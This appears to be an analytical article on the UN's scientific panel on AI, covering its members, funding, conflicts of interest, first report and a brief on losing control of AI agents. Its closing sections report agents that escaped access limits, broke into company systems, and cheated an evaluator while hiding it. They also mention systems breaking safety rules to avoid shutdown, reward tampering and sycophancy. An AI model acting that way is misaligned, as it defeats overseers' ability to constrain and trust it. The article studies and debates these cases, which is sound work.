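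The preliminary report offers some evidence that state ties did not dictate the text. It warns that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture", and Neznamov and both Chinese members let that warning stand. The warning names no country, but one would not expect it from a Panel that took instructions from Moscow or Beijing. Ressa also said that agreement across national lines had been "remarkably easy" on most issues, though she has an interest in saying so.

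### Independence from companies

In 2025 nearly all governments agreed that the Panel should be free of influence from large technology companies. However, the resolution bars only UN employees, including UNICEF staff, so employees of companies such as Google can join.

Four members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, as Oweke pointed out:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
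- Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and also a professor at Stanford.

Oweke doubted that the Panel could be shielded from the industry under these conditions, and noted that employees have accused some of these firms of suppressing unfavourable research. The limit of two members per affiliation does not address this concern, because each firm has only one member.

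The figure of four also leaves out smaller commercial interests. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI in South Africa, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. These ties may vary widely in value, and a public declaration would show how much each is worth.

There is a decent case for having company researchers on the Panel, because firms keep much of what they know about advanced AI to themselves and a group of academics could easily misjudge what the newest systems can do. But the resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, so it could have drawn on that knowledge without giving company employees a say over the text. Company researchers also may not be able to share what they know, since their employers decide what is confidential.

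Members serve unpaid, which adds to the problem because their salaries must come from elsewhere. Bengio said that most members attended two or three meetings a week, and Ressa said that everyone had spent far more time than expected. Most members are paid by a university, but each of these four is paid by a company whose products the Panel assesses.

In September 2026 the criticism shifted from members' employers to donors. Four days after the Panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the "supposedly independent panel" had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Byline Times, the British news outlet that ran the investigation, also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. If so, the acknowledgement matters because the UN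 had until then presented disclosure as a sufficient safeguard. It does not prove that anyone altered a finding, though. A donor with shares in an AI company has weaker means of influencing a report than a Panel member employed by that company, who can argue over every sentence.

### What members must disclose

The UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, both when they apply and while they serve.

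The resolution does not make the declarations public, and as of early December 2026 the UN does not appear to have published any. Outsiders have to rely on two- or three-sentence biographies, which mention jobs but not shares, fees or grants.

On 19 June the European Union asked how the Panel handled conflicts of interest in practice, given how many members have ties to technology companies. It also asked for assurance that members' employers had no access to the Panel's internal discussions. Pakistan also called for safeguards. Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who can attend meetings and see documents. She said members discuss concerns about undue influence among themselves. She did not mention anyone outside the Panel who checks the disclosure forms, or recusal, which would keep members out of passages affecting their employers.

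Other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest in different ways, as Tucker and colleagues explained in July. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The Panel also keeps declarations confidential, but no one has announced a similar committee for it. Tucker and colleagues want published declarations, a standing committee and rules on recusal. They said they had found no evidence of capture.

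Their own article shows how easy such openness is. Beneath it, Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had sat on the High-Level Advisory Body, which proposed the Panel, and the magazine disclosed a grant from the Omidyar Network, which is also one of the Panel's donors.

### Independence from the UN

Guterres announced the secretariat on the day he submitted his list. In the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that ODET, ITU and UNESCO would supply the staff and that Amandeep Gill, the head of ODET, would coordinate them. Member states had not wanted ODET in that role, according to Oweke, but the resolution's wording let the Secretary-General decide, and he chose his own office.

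The preliminary report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine work for ODET and fill all the posts in coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine more, listed as rapporteurs, come from other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO and two from ITU. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, helped edit and draft the text.

Those three matter most for the Panel's independence, because people who draft a text can shape it. They answer to the Panel on substance and to their university on administration. This arrangement is sensible, but it does not fully separate them from the secretariat, since they must also meet its deadlines and share what they produce with it. ODET can therefore see drafts, although the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

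ODET has a stake in those findings because it promotes UN work on AI, and the preliminary report favorably describes two UN projects, a platform for talks and the Secretary-General's proposed fund. Members may well have reached these views on their own. Tucker and colleagues propose a "clear firewall" between the scientific work and ODET, partly so that readers would not have to wonder whether ODET had influenced the findings.

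In one case the Panel clearly did not follow the Secretary-General. At the February press conference, a journalist asked about the use of AI in Gaza, and Guterres replied that he hoped the Panel would help clarify how AI was being turned into weapons. The General Assembly's resolution forbids the Panel to study military AI, and the July report left the subject out. This was an easy test of independence because the Assembly had already decided the matter, but it does show that the members thought they answered to the Assembly rather than to Guterres.

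### Who pays

The resolution gave the Panel no budget. It told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute. In February, a South African journalist pointed out to Guterres that the UN was talking about running out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding".

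The money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar and his wife. The secretariat thanked them in the preliminary report and wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without them. It did not publish the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the help came in kind. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", a requirement that a list of donors' names meets only on a lenient reading.

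All three donor governments have nationals on the Panel, and the Japanese member also advises his government on AI strategy. Spain co-chaired the negotiations in 2025 and offered to host the first in-person meeting, held in Madrid in April. None of this is improper, and without a few willing governments there might have been no report at all. But the Panel relies on a small group of donors and has no other income if they stop paying. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that nobody could trace a particular government's money to a particular piece of work.

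For now, the Panel has to ask for money to hold its meetings. In June, Bengio told the Assembly that the Madrid meeting had been vital and that more would be needed, and he appealed to the governments present to pay for them.

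## The Panel's first reports and their reception

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its members first met on 3 March. By then, the whole Panel had met in person only once, in Madrid. At the launch, Ressa said that the members had written the text in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May, according to a United Nations transcript.

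Some of the haste shows in the executive summary, where members write that automated chemistry labs have made the discovery of materials more than ten times faster. The finding in the underlying chapter is only that such labs collect data more than ten times faster, which need not lead to more discoveries. The summary also puts the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 at over 60 per cent. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, is measured from 1940 and covers only the United States. These slips matter more than they would deep in the text because the UN issued the summary in all six of its official languages but the full report only in English and French.

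### What the members found

The members grouped their findings into seven domains.

| Domain | One of the main findings |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The software tasks that AI agents can finish double in length every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Systems built for one task bring measurable benefits where people and services are ready to use them |
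| The economy | Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by roughly a factor of ten |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
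| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 kinds of governance instrument exist, with little evidence on whether they work |

Ressa gave journalists three headlines: progress is still speeding up, power is gathering in a few hands, and "control is not guaranteed".

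The figure on software tasks comes from METR, a research group that grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. Doubling every four to seven months makes the tasks agents can complete three to eight times longer in a year. The members wrote that if this continued, agents would soon manage work that takes programmers days or weeks. The measure covers only certain software tasks, so it is a poor guide to how fast agents improve at other work. Ressa illustrated the pace with the top score of 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, which a newer model has since beaten. She said that May, when the data ended, "already feels like a while ago".

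On concentration, the members relied on a study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues and on Stanford University's yearly AI Index. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and all others 13. Companies produced 91 per cent of the total. The shares of computing power are approximate because clusters that owners keep secret can't be counted, but the American lead is large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase it.

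Control is the most serious of Ressa's headlines, and in July it had the least evidence behind it. The members wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some systems had broken safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. The members cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, for this idea and much else on safety, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks.

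The members were less careful with some of the evidence on jobs. They cite an American study in which employment fell by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and a Danish one that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They take the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but two studies of different groups of workers cannot show it. Elsewhere in the preliminary report the members are more cautious, and put the labour market on a list of subjects on which they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The questions on that list are:

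- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy;
- what AI will do to the number and quality of jobs, especially for people starting their careers;
- how much AI helps criminals and terrorists to misuse chemistry and biology;
- how much energy, water and minerals AI consumes over its whole life cycle;
- what effects the supply chain has, from mining to the disposal of hardware;
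- which governance instruments work in practice;
- how AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on culture, politics and social cohesion.

This list may be the most useful page for a research funder, but it also weakens any claim that the Panel has settled the facts. Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the secretariat, said in the United Nations launch announcement that the realities in the report were now "independently verified". The Panel's mandate only lets members weigh other people's studies, so they had not verified anything themselves.

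### Evidence and advice

The co-chairs had to defend that mandate for much of the launch. A journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before their release. He was thinking of two Anthropic models on which the US government had just lifted a hold. Bengio replied that the Panel's role was not to make recommendations. Ressa agreed but admitted that this might "sound like a cop-out".

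A reporter from AFP, the French news agency, objected that the IPCC had also largely confined itself to describing the science thirty years earlier, and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different, and that people distort the truth when they mix the two. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. He added that he and other members could still argue for policies elsewhere.

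The reason for the rule is good, but the members did not follow it in the text. They called a UN-based platform for talks with AI developers "one promising option" and wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. In the chapter on human rights, they described regulating the systems that target and amplify content, instead of moderating single posts, as "the most urgent governance shift required". Ressa herself called this the report's "strongest directional claim". It is hard to think of a rule that would permit these sentences but forbid an answer about vetting new models.

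### The definition of AI

Two weeks after the launch, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized the report's definition of AI systems: "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". He compared it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the word "designed" in its AI Act of 2024. The Panel's definition mentions neither a designer nor objectives, and Salvaggio argued that governments that rely on it will lose sight of the people responsible. He also objected to the phrase "learn from experience" because it makes software sound human, and he traced the wording to Bengio's warnings about human extinction, which he regards as free advertising for the industry.

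Salvaggio is right about the wording but less convincing about its effects. He concedes that the members call design and deployment decisions the "primary drivers of harm". They also write that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". One of their best examples of the effects of design is an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, and a version that gave guided hints improved them by 127 per cent. In a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than students without AI, while the guided version largely avoided this problem. A legal definition also does not decide who is liable. The EU's definition also does not mention who sets a system's objectives, but the AI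 Act places duties on the companies that supply and use AI.

His complaint fits some other passages better. The members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, in order "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". The sentence omits the companies that trained the chatbots and chose what to reward, so a reader could think the chatbots came up with this themselves.

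Salvaggio also noticed that the harms in the case studies come mostly from large language models and the benefits from other kinds of AI. The members more or less admit this. They say general-purpose systems are their main subject, but their firmest evidence of benefit is for systems built for one task, such as the software that helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Governments deciding whether to buy chatbots for schools or clinics therefore get less help than the long list of benefits suggests.

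### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel presented its report to governments in Geneva on 6 July, the first morning of the Global Dialogue. More than 3,000 people took part over two days, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Guterres opened the meeting by warning against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, as programmers do when they accept whatever code an AI writes. He proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all data centres run on renewable energy by 2030 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. According to the ITU, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia hoped the meeting would spark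 "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

The United States also attended, five months after voting against the Panel's members. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, for the European Commission, stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

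The co-chairs' summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence". According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build "capacity, not access alone". The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. CADE also includes human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the recurring themes.

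The summary's phrase about capacity and access closely matches the Panel's finding that the AI divide "is not just about access". This is the clearest sign in the summary of the report's influence, but it does not prove that the report changed anyone's mind. Developing countries had asked for capacity-building throughout the 2025 negotiations, so the Panel and the co-chairs may both have heard the same demand.

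The Geneva meeting produced no prescriptions, although Ressa had said at the launch that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". The summary contains the co-chairs' non-binding observations. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The Global Network Initiative reported that participants at a side meeting complained that UN processes on AI do not show how outsiders' contributions shape the results.

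Experts who met privately on 23 July were more positive. Several told Tanner and colleagues that the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. These are anonymous remarks from one meeting, but they make it plausible that the report helped early on to put safety on an agenda that governments would otherwise have filled with development.

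### The brief on loss of control

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's thematic brief of 21 September 2026, describes a kind of case that the members had known mainly from laboratories. It took place at OpenAI while they were finishing their report. According to the brief, between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on what they could reach, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The members based this account on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

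The members use "loss of control" to mean that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Whether the OpenAI incident fits this definition depends on the word "reliably". The company's agents did not escape for good, so on a strict reading nobody lost control of them. On a looser reading, the company's failure to constrain them is enough. The members avoid choosing between these readings by calling the incident a warning about one possible route to loss of control.

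That route begins in training, when developers reward a model for good results. The model may find a way to earn the reward without doing what they wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. If it interferes with the scoring itself, they call it reward tampering. A model that has learned such habits is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Bengio said in the Panel's press release that humans could lose control when an agent has a misaligned goal, is able to pursue it and works in an environment that lets it do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

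The members conclude that stopping these agents does not guarantee that humans can control more capable ones, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. They decline to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but add that this uncertainty is not evidence of safety. Because failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, they review how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. They present these practices as options without recommending any.

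The press release was blunter, stating that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That claim needs more evidence than one incident, which can show only that safeguards failed at one company. The line still spread, and Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) used it as the headline but left out the Panel's statement that it was not predicting a severe loss of control.

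### Misalignment or misconduct

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published the fullest criticism two weeks later, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the Panel had chosen this case first over any other incident. Timing is part of the answer, since the Panel released an unedited text so that world leaders could read it during the General Assembly's High-Level Week. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. But in choosing this case, the Panel set aside the environment and child safety, which it had named in July as likely subjects.

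Their main charge is that the members blamed the model for a company's failings. They wrote that the system had not failed: "It did exactly what it was built to do." They argued that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach the goal. Tanner and colleagues had already attributed the breach to people, describing it in their summary of the July discussion as the work of "OpenAI researchers testing prerelease models".

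Part of this dispute is about words. Researchers use "misalignment" to describe a system that does what its training rewarded instead of what its makers wanted, and OpenAI did not want its agents to break into another company. The Panel's press release also says that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The members wrote in the brief that terms such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". That sentence supplies what Salvaggio had found lacking in July, whether or not the members had his article in mind.

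The critics have a stronger case where the members overlook their own disclaimer. Based on what the agents wrote, the members say that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. Tucker and colleagues object that such text shows only what is plausible given the training data and the context. That may go too far, because a model's written reasoning can still help predict what it does. But in July the Panel itself had called it "essential" to check that such reasoning is faithful, and a claim about self-sacrifice needs that check more than most. The evidence that the agents broke out and hid their cheating does not depend on that claim.

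The two sides disagree mainly about the remedy. Tucker and colleagues think that liability for corporate misconduct is reason enough to act, without appealing to contested scenarios of catastrophe. The Panel's members discuss liability too, but say courts would struggle to establish causes, decide what counts as reasonable care and deal with losses too large for one firm. The critics have the better argument about this incident, because the company that ran the tests and the one that suffered the break-in are both known. Liability would do less to address the Panel's larger worry, that training produces agents that later safeguards cannot contain, because courts can award damages only after the harm and only if someone is left to pay.

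At the end of September, the brief and the preliminary report were the only publications on the Panel's website. The Panel has promised to post updated versions of the brief there. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.
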